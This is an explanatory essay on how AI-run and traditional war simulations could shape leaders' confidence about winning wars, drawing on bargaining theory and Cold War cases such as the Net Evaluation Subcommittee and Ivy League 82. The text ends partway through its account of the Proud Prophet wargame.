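# How AI-Run War Simulations Could Affect Leaders' Beliefs About Winning Wars

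## What counts as winning a war, and what is a strategic simulation?

A strategic simulation imitates a war or crisis to inform strategy. The term covers officers arguing over a map, programs that calculate how many missile silos would survive an attack, and, more recently, games in which AI models play presidents and generals without human players. Armed forces have used strategic simulations since the nineteenth century, when the Prussian army trained its officers with a board game called Kriegsspiel. AI models can now play and summarise such games thousands of times, and the results could affect how confident leaders are about winning a war.

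Leaders need simulation most where they lack experience, and they have almost no experience of nuclear war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945 on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear powers have ever used them against each other. Armies learned to use the machine gun by trial and error, as the historian Theodore Draper observed in a 1983 lecture printed in The New York Review of Books, but no sane person would try to learn nuclear war that way. Fred Iklé, as under secretary of defense, supervised the drafting of the Reagan administration's guidance for nuclear war. He once remarked during a breakfast conversation on the subject that nobody really knew what they were talking about, because "we have no empirical feedback on nuclear war", the reporter Richard Halloran writes in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008).

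Every estimate of the outcome therefore comes from some sort of model. A June 1955 NATO exercise on the effects of battlefield nuclear weapons estimated that 268 bombs on German soil would kill 1.5 to 1.7 million people in under three days. A US Defense Department study in the 1960s put American deaths in a nuclear war at 30 to 150 million, even if the attackers tried to avoid heavily populated areas. Draper cites both figures. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an advisory body to Congress, reviewed calculations of large attacks on military targets and found that deaths might run as high as 20 million. Some of the spread is to be expected because these studies assumed different attacks, but there are no observations to check any of them against.

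### Three meanings of winning

People who argue about whether a country could win a war often mean different things by "winning". Military victory means defeating the enemy's forces. Political victory means achieving the goals for which the state went to war. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, thought nobody should start a war without first being clear about those goals. A state makes a net gain if the war leaves it better off than it would have been without the war.

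Net gain is the hardest of these to achieve, because the alternative to war is seldom nothing. It is the best settlement that the state could have had without fighting. A war is winnable, in the strict sense, only if it is likely to leave the state better off than that settlement would. (The bargaining account of war, which treats fighting as a costly substitute for a deal, starts from the same comparison.)

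Suppose a country wants an island that its neighbour holds. The neighbour has 200 nuclear missiles and has offered to share the island equally. The country attacks, destroys 190 of the missiles and takes the whole island, and the neighbour fires the remaining ten at the attacker's cities. A staff officer could report a military victory, because 95 per cent of the targets were destroyed, and a political victory, because the island changed hands. But the country has lost its cities and gained only half an island more than it was offered. OTA examined a ten-missile attack on American oil refineries and found that the economy could recover, but that the economic damage and social dislocation could be immense.

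Some strategists have defined winning a war by comparing the two sides afterward, without comparing the outcome to peace. Paul Nitze, who helped shape American nuclear policy from the 1950s to the 1980s, wrote in 1956 that to "win" a nuclear war meant to end it in a better position than the adversary. He thought a decisive win quite possible, since even a small initial advantage could grow quickly as the war went on. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* and adds that clear American superiority at the time made the idea easier to hold. By Nitze's measure, a country that lost half its people would beat a country that lost nearly all of them. The measure may be sensible for a commander already at war, but it is nearly useless to a leader deciding whether to start one.

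### The dispute over nuclear victory

The best-known case for planning to win a nuclear war is "Victory Is Possible", a 1980 article in *Foreign Policy* by the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne. A year earlier, in *Nuclear strategy*, Gray had asked what would happen if the threat of retaliation failed to deter an attack. He argued that a president with no theory of victory would have to surrender or carry on without a clear strategy. Gray and Payne added that nuclear war, unlike Armageddon, could end in many ways. They complained that officials in Washington who thought it unsurvivable were distorting American defence planning so badly that the belief was becoming self-fulfilling.

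Their stated aim was to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery". This required weapons that could promptly destroy the targets the Kremlin valued most, and defences against incoming missiles. Accounts differ on how many American deaths were considered tolerable. Krepon gives 100 million. A hostile post on the same blog, Arms Control Wonk (2012), says Payne was willing to call 20 million deaths a win, and other writers usually quote this figure. Twenty million was about one in eleven Americans at the time.

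Neither man recommended that the United States start such a war. In the foreword to *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), a collection of Gray's papers, Payne writes that Gray's highest scholarly priority was preventing nuclear war, and that Gray thought planning for deterrence to fail could make that failure less likely. The reasoning is that an enemy who expects to lose at every level of fighting has less reason to attack.

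The political scientist Louis René Beres objected to the argument in *Victory Is Not Possible* (1983). He wrote that American plans for fighting a nuclear war would deter Soviet leaders no more than the existing strategy did, that the medical evidence on death and disease ruled out survival, and that a war ought to bring some benefit, which a nuclear war could not. Senior officials doubted that anyone could contain the fighting, and General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1982, said he saw little chance of a nuclear war staying limited. Draper worried that the more a plan promised to spare cities and hit only weapons, the more tempting it would be to try.

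Much of this disagreement comes from the two camps making different comparisons. Gray and Payne compared victory with defeat in a war that had already broken out, and they set recovery as the standard. Beres and Draper compared fighting the war with avoiding it. A country might recover from 20 million deaths and still be far worse off than if it had never fought, so both camps could be right by their own standards. The calculations did not settle the remaining factual question of whether the damage would be limited enough for a country to recover. OTA acknowledged that the consequences of a large attack on military targets "might be endurable", on the scale of past wars and epidemics, but stressed how uncertain all such predictions were.

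The Reagan administration took both positions at once. In March 1982 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, signed a classified planning document requiring American forces to prevail in a long nuclear war and make the Soviet Union end it early, on terms favourable to the United States. In April Reagan said publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Weinberger told reporters that a secretary of defense who planned not to prevail deserved impeachment, then wrote to Draper that a nuclear war could have no winners. Draper thought this two-faced. The statements are easier to reconcile if "prevail" means military victory and "no winners" means that neither side gains overall, though a Soviet planner who read the leaked document in *The New York Times* had no particular reason to interpret it that way.

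Reagan's sentence became an international declaration on 21 November 1985, when he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included it in the joint statement from their Geneva summit. In the statement, which the Reagan Library publishes, they also stressed the importance of preventing any war between their countries, nuclear or conventional, and pledged not to seek military superiority. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the principle in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated it on 3 January 2022 in a statement carried by China Daily. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn (2022), a former US energy secretary and a former senator, welcomed this as the first time the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had affirmed the principle together.

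The declaration commits political leaders, but it did not end the argument among strategists. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had claimed in 2006 that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia or China in a first strike, a claim about military victory. A paper from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has separate chapters on a "Red" theory of victory, meaning the adversary's, and a "Blue" one. In Military Strategy Magazine (2025), Thomas Rijntalder argues that states are increasingly likely to adopt strategies of limited nuclear war, in which nuclear use stops short of an all-out exchange against cities and homelands. Such a strategy depends on a judgment about where the other side would stop, and in peacetime states can test that judgment only by simulation.

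### Kinds of strategic simulation

Strategic simulations differ mainly in who makes the decisions and in what the sponsor has at the end.

| Kind | Who decides | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wargame | Human players, within rules | The players' choices and, if someone took notes, their reasons |
| Computer combat model | Nobody during the calculation; analysts fix the forces and plans beforehand | Numbers, such as weapons destroyed or people killed |
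| Command exercise | Officials or military staffs, often following a script | Practice, and a list of procedures that failed |
| AI-run simulation | AI models, which play sides, decide outcomes, or both | Written moves and reasons, and counts across many plays |

The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) defines a wargame by four features: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. Proud Prophet, a secret American game played in 1983, is a famous example. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme and helped to write the definition, conceded in a Hoover Institution interview that the definition fits the historical record badly. When her team began collecting old games for an archive, they found board games, video games, discussions around a table and exercises that included a game. The reports on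 the Sigma games, which American officials played about Vietnam in the 1960s, open with a statement that Sigma was not a wargame in the typical sense. The exact boundary matters less than whether the game has people in it who can choose badly or do something the designer never thought of.

After the players move, someone decides what happens next, a step called adjudication. In the Sigma games of 1964, a control team of regional and military experts adjudicated. If the American side bombed North Vietnam, the team decided how effective the bombing was, how the American public reacted and whether Hanoi changed course. Other games use dice, a rulebook or a computer. Whatever the method, the players learn how war works in a world the adjudicator made, so a control team with more faith in bombing would have shown the same players different results.

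A computer combat model has no players who can make unexpected decisions. Analysts enter each side's weapons, targets and plans, and the program calculates the losses. Draper describes a 1968 analysis of this general type, which estimated that more Americans would die if the United States struck first than if the Soviet Union did. The analysts had assumed that the side striking first would aim at military targets and the side retaliating would aim mostly at cities, and that assumption alone is nearly enough to produce the result.

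Such calculations also leave out most of what someone would need to judge net gain. The nuclear studies described in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* covered only direct effects, and all assumed a "two-shot" war in which the Soviet Union attacks, the United States retaliates and the fighting ends. Analysts had not yet properly formulated the question of how well either country would recover. The models could therefore be used to assess military victory and the number of dead, but readers had to make the comparison with peace themselves.

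In a command exercise, participants rehearse what they are supposed to do, and strategy is mostly settled beforehand. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) record that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev took part in one in 1972 and, according to a general who was there, trembled when he had to press a button.

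AI-run simulations mostly use language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on text and can read and write prose. The organisers give the model a written scenario and a role, such as president of one of the two states. This AI player writes out its move, often with reasons. A person, a set of fixed rules or a second model then determines the outcome, and the players receive the new situation as text. One complete play of the game is called a run. Schneider needed three years to put about 115 teams, 580 players in all, through one crisis game, whereas software can complete hundreds of runs without anyone having to arrange sessions. Schneider's group has since given a different game, about AI weapons in a crisis between the United States and China, to both people and language models.

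With that many runs, researchers need a way to compare them, and many use an escalation ladder, which ranks steps up in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A simple ladder, close to the sequence that Draper describes, goes from conventional fighting to battlefield nuclear weapons, then to missiles that can cross a continent, and finally to missiles that can cross an ocean. Researchers can then record the highest rung that each side reached in each run. The ladder began as an aid to decision-making. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* describes how an American president would have to consider the likely Soviet reply before each step up. The ladder may make escalation look more orderly than it is, because it suggests that both sides see the same rungs and take them one at a time. An attack that one government regards as a limited step may look to the other like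 the start of an all-out war.

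## Why does a leader's belief about winning affect whether war starts?

When two governments want the same territory, they can divide it or fight over it. Neither will accept less in a division than it expects to gain by fighting, so if both expect to win, each will demand more than the other is willing to give. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Political scientists call it mutual optimism when both sides rate their chances so highly that they cannot both be right. Simulations are one source of leaders' estimates of their chances.

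Blainey blamed much of this optimism on national moods, patriotic feeling and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why even leaders who reason well and know that war is costly end up fighting. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on it without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what kept them from reaching such a deal.

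### How optimism removes the room for a deal

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100 to each. A war would cost each side 15, and the winner would take the whole prize. Both agree that A has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A can expect to win 70 on average, less its costs of 15, so it will not settle for less than 55. B can expect 30, less its costs of 15, so it will not settle for less than 15. The two minimums add up to 70, which leaves 30 to bargain over, the same as the total cost of the war. Any division that gives A between 55 and 85 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

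Now suppose B rates its own chance of winning at 65 per cent instead of 30. B will not settle for less than 50 and A still wants at least 55, so no division of the 100 satisfies both.

In general, let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, r be B's estimate of its own chance, C be the two sides' costs added together, and V be the value of the prize. Every possible deal disappears when

p + r > 1 + C/V

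In the example the left side is 1.35 and the right side is 1.30.

| Beliefs | A's estimate | B's estimate | Cost to each | A's minimum | B's minimum | Room for a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.30 | 15 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Mild optimism | 0.60 | 0.60 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Strong optimism | 0.70 | 0.65 | 15 | 55 | 50 | None (5 short) |
| Certainty, ruinous war | 1.00 | 1.00 | 150 | −50 | −50 | The whole prize |

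The second row shows mutual optimism that still leaves room for a deal, because the costs of war outweigh the error in the estimates. For given costs, whether a deal is possible depends only on the sum of the two estimates, so a deal can be ruled out even when one side is quite modest about its chances. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. With Japan at 0.50, any Russian estimate above 0.80 would rule out a deal at the costs in the example. The Tsar's government made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because it thought Japan was too weak to attack.

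The arithmetic assumes that the sides can divide the prize, that leaders do not enjoy gambling, and that whoever decides on war also bears its costs. Fearon defends the first two assumptions as reasonable for most disputes. He deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Such a leader acts as if C were smaller than it is.

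Fearon also thought Blainey had overstated his case, since two states can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight. Suppose attacking first gives an advantage, so A wins 70 per cent of the time if it attacks first and B wins 65 per cent of the time if it does. These are the same numbers as in the earlier example, but here both estimates are correct. A needs 55 to refrain from attacking and B needs 50, which add up to more than 100, so no peaceful division is stable. Fearon doubted that this alone had caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

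Agreement about relative power can even contribute to war when that power is shifting. If both states expect A to grow much stronger, B knows that A will demand more later and cannot make a binding promise not to. B may then attack while its chances are still good. In Fearon's analysis, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack.

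### When the war costs more than the prize

In a nuclear war, the costs could easily exceed the value of anything the two sides were fighting over. If each side's cost rises to 150 while the prize stays at 100, even a state that is certain to win would end up 50 worse off than if it had handed over the entire prize. Overestimating the chance of victory therefore can't make the war worthwhile for either side. In the formula, the right side becomes 4, while the left side can never exceed 2.

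A simulation could still mislead a leader about such a war by lowering the expected cost. Suppose a program assumes that a first strike would destroy nearly all of the enemy's missiles, so it estimates the attacker's losses at 20 instead of 150. A leader who also expects to win nine times out of ten would value the war at 70. The estimate of victory matters a great deal at a cost of 20, although it did not matter at 150. Overstating the prize can mislead a leader in the same way, because Fearon's model measures costs relative to what is at stake. A leader who believes the nation's survival depends on the dispute will accept losses that would otherwise be absurd.

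A simulation could also lead a leader to believe that war is coming anyway. The leader would then compare war now with war later, instead of comparing war with a settlement. A leader who expects to lose 150 by fighting today and 200 by fighting in five years would prefer to fight today, even though handing over the whole prize would mean losing only 100. Theorists have studied a version of this problem in which neither state wants to attack, but each would if it expected the other to. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two governments would fail to resolve this by talking if coordination were the only obstacle. But he was writing about leaders who form their expectations from diplomacy and intelligence. A leader who has watched the enemy strike first in most of a thousand simulated crises has another reason to fear an attack, and talking with the enemy may not remove that fear.

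### Whether rational leaders can both expect to win

Blainey's explanation has a logical problem. If B is willing to fight, B presumably has some reason to expect success, and A should take that into account. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) developed this idea into a proof that, under certain conditions, mutual optimism cannot cause rational states to go to war.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number, then decide at the same time whether to play. If both agree, the higher number wins a point from the lower, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A naive Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, since those numbers beat an unknown roll more often than they lose to it. But Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She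 should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too and will do the same, so a 5 can also only tie or lose. That leaves only a 6, and two players who both have a 6 will tie and pay the fee for nothing. So neither should play, whatever they roll.

If secret reports on the quality of each army replace the dice, the other side's willingness to fight should make a leader less willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay found that this result survives some imperfect reasoning, including a tendency to ignore unpleasant information. It can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that differences in information don't explain. It also assumes that either side can choose a settlement up to the last moment, as if a phone call from either capital could always stop the war.

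Slantchev and Tarar disputed that assumption in a 2011 reply, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. They argued that optimism leads to war through bargaining, because an optimistic state makes a low offer and accepts some risk that the other side will refuse it. To apply their model to the earlier numbers, suppose B holds the whole prize and does not know whether A is strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. A strong A would accept 55, and a weak A would accept 15. If B offers 55, it keeps 45 and is sure of peace. If B offers 15, it keeps 85 when A is weak, but when A is strong there is a war, which is worth only 15 to B. B does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below four in seven, or about 57 per cent, but that offer leads to war if A turns out to be strong.

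In this model, war can start with less optimism than the simple formula requires. If B thinks a strong A and a weak A are equally likely, it rates its overall chance of winning at 0.50. A strong A rates its chance at 0.70. The sum is 1.20, below the threshold of 1.30, so both would prefer some divisions to fighting. War can still start because B risks it to try to get a better division.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected to this kind of explanation. Once A refuses the low offer, B knows that A is strong, and B would gladly concede 55, so B is no longer optimistic when the fighting begins. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this holds only if there are just two possible types of A. With three or more, B may still think after a refusal that A is only moderately strong. They also argue that if B could stop any war by reopening talks, B would never concede anything, since A could not fight without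 B's consent, and A would be stuck permanently with an arrangement it liked less than war. This part of the reply is convincing, because a government that has decided to attack does not need its victim's permission. But it does not show that leaders may ignore what the other side's behaviour implies about its strength.

In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (2020), Debs explains why leaders often learn little from an enemy's readiness to fight. A state may fight because it has good news about the military balance, or because it cares so much about the issue that it will fight at bad odds. If Bob sometimes played the dice game with a 2 because he enjoys it, Alice could no longer infer a high roll from his agreement to play. Debs argues that Russian officials in July 1914 lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because of their high resolve. When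 Russia mobilised, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Leaders also learn little from an enemy's confident public statements, since the enemy's leaders have political reasons to predict a quick victory whatever their private reports contain.

In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay dropped their earlier assumption that war requires both sides' agreement and let either side start one alone. They found that mutual optimism is not necessary for war and is sometimes not sufficient. In one of their examples, every type of state is pessimistic based on its own information, yet war can still break out. In the equilibrium where this happens, only states with a hidden weakness hold back from attacking, so a state without the weakness can treat restraint as a sign of vulnerability and attack. More generally, if some possible private report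 would make one side optimistic, the probability of war before either side sees its report is above zero. This is the more worrying result for strategic simulation, because a misleading simulation in one capital could be enough to start a war.

### What confident players do

The theory so far concerns idealised states, but Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested the link between confidence and attack on real people in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). About 200 volunteers played the leaders of rival countries in a crisis over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, each volunteer predicted their own rank among all the players. Accurate predictions would have averaged the middle rank, but people tended to place themselves higher. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with more testosterone expected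 to do better, but this relationship disappeared when men and women were analysed separately, so the researchers could not distinguish the hormone's effect from that of any other difference between the sexes.

The experiment supports Blainey's claim that people enter conflicts expecting too much. It is weaker evidence that the expectation causes the attack, because Johnson's team measured confidence but did not change it. Aggressiveness might make a person both boastful and quick to attack. The volunteers were also not heads of government, and their decisions put no lives at risk.

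*The Prompt War* (2025) tested the effect of changing the odds of victory, though on a language model rather than on leaders. The researchers gave the model written scenarios for five kinds of military intervention, varied details such as the probability of victory and the expected casualties, and ran each version 100 times. The model favoured intervention more strongly when the stated probability of victory was high. Its scores also varied more from run to run in those versions, with a standard deviation about two points larger on average, although support for a partner state showed no clear effect. So an optimistic estimate from one program could make another program's advice more aggressive, and a single answer would be least reliable when the model most strongly favoured intervention.

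### Secret simulations and shared ones

Suppose A and B each build a simulation of the same war and keep the results secret. Whether this makes war more likely depends on how accurate the simulations are compared with the guesses they replace. If the true odds are even, but national pride had led the two leaders to estimate their chances of winning at 0.70 and 0.65, two accurate simulations would bring the sum of their estimates back to 1. That would restore the room for a deal, even though neither side saw the other's results. But if each team builds optimistic assumptions about its own side into the program, the leaders will keep their inflated estimates and be able to cite the results to justify them.

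Fearon lists emotion, the complexity of war and private information as sources of conflicting estimates. A secret simulation might reduce the effect of emotion, but it can easily add to the disagreement caused by complexity and private information. A country's simulation will contain facts about its own forces that its rival does not have. Even with identical facts, two competent teams may make different assumptions about, for example, how long an army fights after losing its supplies.

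In principle, A should lower its estimate of its chance of winning when it sees that B, which has its own simulation, is also standing firm. But A could find an excuse not to: B might be bluffing, B might care more about the prize than A had thought, or A might believe its own simulation is better. The last excuse resembles the case in which Fey and Ramsay concede that their result can fail, where the two sides disagree for reasons that go beyond their information.

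A cannot easily settle the matter by announcing its simulation results, since any state would claim a favourable simulation if the claim won concessions. To prove the result, A would have to reveal the forces and plans behind it, which could spoil them. A simulated victory is therefore harder to use in bargaining the more it depends on surprise. Japan had this problem in 1904. It had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe claims without proof, and a full explanation would have compromised the attack.

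If both leaders see the same simulation and believe it, their estimates of their own chances of winning can no longer add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose it gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would give up 15 per cent of what is in dispute to avoid war. A will accept 45 per cent or more and B will accept 25 per cent or more, which leaves 30 per cent to bargain over. The estimate does not have to be accurate, as long as both sides believe it. Getting them to believe it would be difficult, because each has reasons to hide its best weapons and exaggerate the rest when supplying the data.

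Two sides that agree on the odds of winning may still go to war for other reasons. Each may misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer, and Fearon showed that this uncertainty can cause war even between states that agree completely about their relative strength. If both believe a forecast that one side will be far stronger in ten years, the other could have a reason to attack now. In a nuclear crisis, the expected losses would matter more than the odds of victory. If both leaders believed a simulation in which even the side that struck first lost more than it gained, neither would have a reason to start the war, and each would have less reason to expect an attack from the other. If they believed a simulation in which the side that struck first escaped most of the damage, both would want to strike first, even though they agreed about how the war would go.

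## Have simulations changed leaders' minds about nuclear war?

American and Soviet leaders watched simulated nuclear wars throughout the Cold War, and several of these simulations are said to have frightened a leader into caution. These claims are hard to check because a historian would need to know what the leader thought beforehand, what the leader saw, and what changed afterwards, and governments kept most of this secret. Often the only account of a leader's reaction comes from an aide writing decades later.

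### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1957–1963

The best-documented case comes from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret body of the US National Security Council. Nearly every year it estimated the "net" result of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, meaning each side's losses in people, weapons and industry after both had attacked. Its reports were closer to damage calculations than to wargames, because the staff decided in advance how the war would begin and what each side would try to hit. The summaries in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear* (2014) show how the estimates changed.

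| Report | War assumed | American dead | Enemy dead | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 46 or 85 million, depending on air defences | Not in the summary | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China | Balance favours the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, US forces on alert | 60 million | 96 million Soviets | Soviet Union hurt more; war not settled |
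| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million Soviets, 76 million Chinese | Damage almost beyond assessment |
| 1962 | Either side strikes first in 1965 | Millions | Millions | Balance favours the United States |
| 1963 | Either side strikes first, 1964–68 | "High casualties" | "High casualties" | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

President Eisenhower's officials could read the early reports as evidence that the United States would win a nuclear war but suffer terrible damage. In the 1958 study, Soviet forces exploded 553 nuclear weapons on the United States and killed more than a quarter of its population. At its worst, lethal fallout covered half the country. American retaliation cut Soviet economic output by three quarters, and the subcommittee concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". That is a win by Nitze's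 measure, which only compares the two surviving countries with each other.

Gerard Smith, a State Department official, responded to that briefing by raising questions about morality and excessive destruction. Eisenhower, who also heard it, thought the level of destruction was about right but should go no higher, and he objected to planning for "a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union". He asked for a study of which targets would best deter an attack. In October 1959 General Thomas Hickey and the subcommittee's staff answered that striking a mix of military and urban targets would leave the United States far enough ahead to prevail in the end. The first unified American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), rested on that assumption.

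Officials defined prevailing as the United States surviving as a nation while its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. Hickey's staff warned that prevailing would become "questionable" once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, but the plan went ahead. So the subcommittee's most traceable effect in the Eisenhower years was on a war plan, and it supported confidence that the United States could prevail.

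John F. Kennedy heard his first briefing from the subcommittee on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, called it "an awesome experience", and it was probably after this meeting that Kennedy told him, "And we call ourselves the human race." Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, remembered a general lecturing as if to a kindergarten class and Kennedy walking out in the middle, according to The American Prospect, a political magazine. He also said they never had another such briefing. He was wrong on that point at least, because Kennedy is on the attendance list for the next one, in 1962.

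Nobody seems to doubt that the briefing appalled Kennedy, but it is less clear whether he learned anything from it. Rusk wrote in 1990 that if any of them had doubts, the briefing convinced them that nuclear war must never be fought. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote much closer to the event that it confirmed harsh facts Kennedy already knew, including that neither country could win in any rational sense. According to a note taken for Vice President Johnson, Kennedy also asked whether anyone had assessed the damage that a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. The American Prospect took the note as evidence that the generals were presenting a plan for an American surprise attack in 1963. The National Security Archive rejects this reading because the subcommittee was analysing its usual scenario, a Soviet surprise attack, and other offices wrote the war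 plans.

He got them over the next two years. In the 1962 report, a North Vietnamese invasion of South Vietnam and Laos grew into a general war with China and the Soviet Union. The staff worked through a Soviet first strike and an American one, and found that the balance favoured the United States in both. A year later they found no such advantage, even if the United States launched first. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, briefed the National Security Council on 12 September 1963. According to the record of the meeting, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that striking first no longer offered an advantage.

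This is stronger evidence than any memoir because someone wrote down the president's conclusion at the time, it followed directly from the finding, and the previous year's finding had pointed the other way. But the people around Kennedy already held that view. In the autumn of 1961 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had rejected a full first-strike capability as infeasible, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to its published records of the period. In 1962 McNamara scribbled on a memorandum that a worsened relative military position after a nuclear war was not a meaningful idea to him when each side could destroy the other's civilisation. In February 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that planners who thought America would win by killing 100 million Russians for 30 million Americans were "living in a total dreamland".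 Even the phrase "nuclear stalemate" had already appeared in an earlier Pentagon study, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that study, and a colonel on the Joint Staff had forwarded a summary to Bundy.

The briefing may still have mattered because an Air Force general gave it. Kennedy's officials had some fear that people in the armed forces, especially the Air Force, favoured a first strike, and the general reported that one would not work. Civilians who already thought so could now cite the military's own figures. *The End of Victory* (2022), Edward Kaplan's history of the subcommittee, similarly treats its reports as a regular part of how two presidents decided their war aims and the size of their forces. That kind of influence is more plausible than a leader changing his mind in a single morning.

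The conclusion also had less effect than one might expect. The SIOP kept an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. General Johnson told the meeting that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments, but this did not reassure Rusk. He said that if both sides believed neither would use nuclear weapons, one of them would be tempted to push the other too far. Two months later the subcommittee finished a study of how to fight a nuclear war in a discriminating way and end it on acceptable terms. Colonel William Smith, who reviewed a late draft, noted that some readers might object that it "makes the unreal seem possible".

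In 1964 the subcommittee's staff examined a military crisis in Western Europe and reported commanders' doubts that NATO's forces were well placed to stop a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. This implied that McNamara's strategy would be harder and more expensive than he had been saying. James Goodby, who worked on the study, recalled that McNamara became "visibly angry" during the briefing and the next day proposed abolishing the subcommittee. President Johnson agreed to the abolition. In his memorandum, McNamara gave only administrative reasons, such as duplicated work, and Goodby was speaking fifty years later. Still, the Archive's account treats McNamara's dislike of the report as a key part of why the subcommittee was abolished.

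### Reagan and Ivy League 82

Ronald Reagan had feared and disliked nuclear weapons for years before he saw the US nuclear war plan, the SIOP. Before he took office, some of his advisers had wondered whether he would retaliate on warning of a Soviet missile attack. He received his first full briefing on the plan on 26 February 1982, just before a large command exercise called Ivy League 82. The briefing outline, which appears in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, put American deaths in a massive Soviet attack as high as 80 million without civil defence.

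The exercise ran from 1 to 5 March. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, played the vice president. The scenario is still classified, but officials described it to *The Wall Street Journal*. In it, fighting broke out in Korea, Southwest Asia and Europe, Soviet forces used chemical weapons, and Rogers ordered the use of tactical nuclear weapons in response. On the fourth day, a 5,000-megaton Soviet attack killed the president in the White House, and Helms ordered a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. According to one unsourced account, the players applauded.

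Reagan visited the players on the first day. Thomas Reed, the aide who arranged his briefings, later wrote that Reagan saw a preview of the attack in which much of the United States "turned into a sea of red", and that his questions showed he was trying to understand the consequences of a nuclear exchange. In his diary for that day, Reagan mentioned only work on speeches. The National Security Archive concludes that it remains unknown what he thought of the briefing and the exercise, though they may have strengthened feelings he already had.

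Reed had known Reagan for years and was in the room, so his account deserves some weight. But he describes a president paying attention, and says little about what Reagan believed before the exercise. Reagan said publicly in April that a nuclear war cannot be won, but he had long held similar views and might have said so without the exercise. His next known decision about nuclear war was to approve detailed arrangements for dispersing and hiding potential presidential successors during one.

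Ivy League was a poor test of whether a war was worth fighting, because it was not designed to be one. The Joint Chiefs called it a "no fault exercise", meant to test whether the procedures worked, in which nobody would second-guess the basic decisions. A CIA official who took part in the companion exercise on presidential succession found it partly realistic and partly implausible. The command post became preoccupied with how to reconstitute Congress shortly after a massive exchange of missiles, when both sides' bombers were still three hours from their targets.

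If the briefers followed their outline, they may have made nuclear war look more controllable than it was. They planned to tell Reagan that he could exclude certain targets, such as cities, from an attack. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, later explained that the targeting staff had defined "city" in a way that meant a strike that excluded cities would still have destroyed them.

### Proud Prophet, 1983

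Proud Prophet was a full wargame designed to test whether American strategy would work. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed it and led the control team. Play began on 13 June 1983 and took twelve days. Several hundred people took part, and the Hoover Institution lists the State Department, the CIA and teams from many of the major commands among them. Secretary of Defense Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins, so that other players wouldn't change how they played or leak the two men's involvement to the press.

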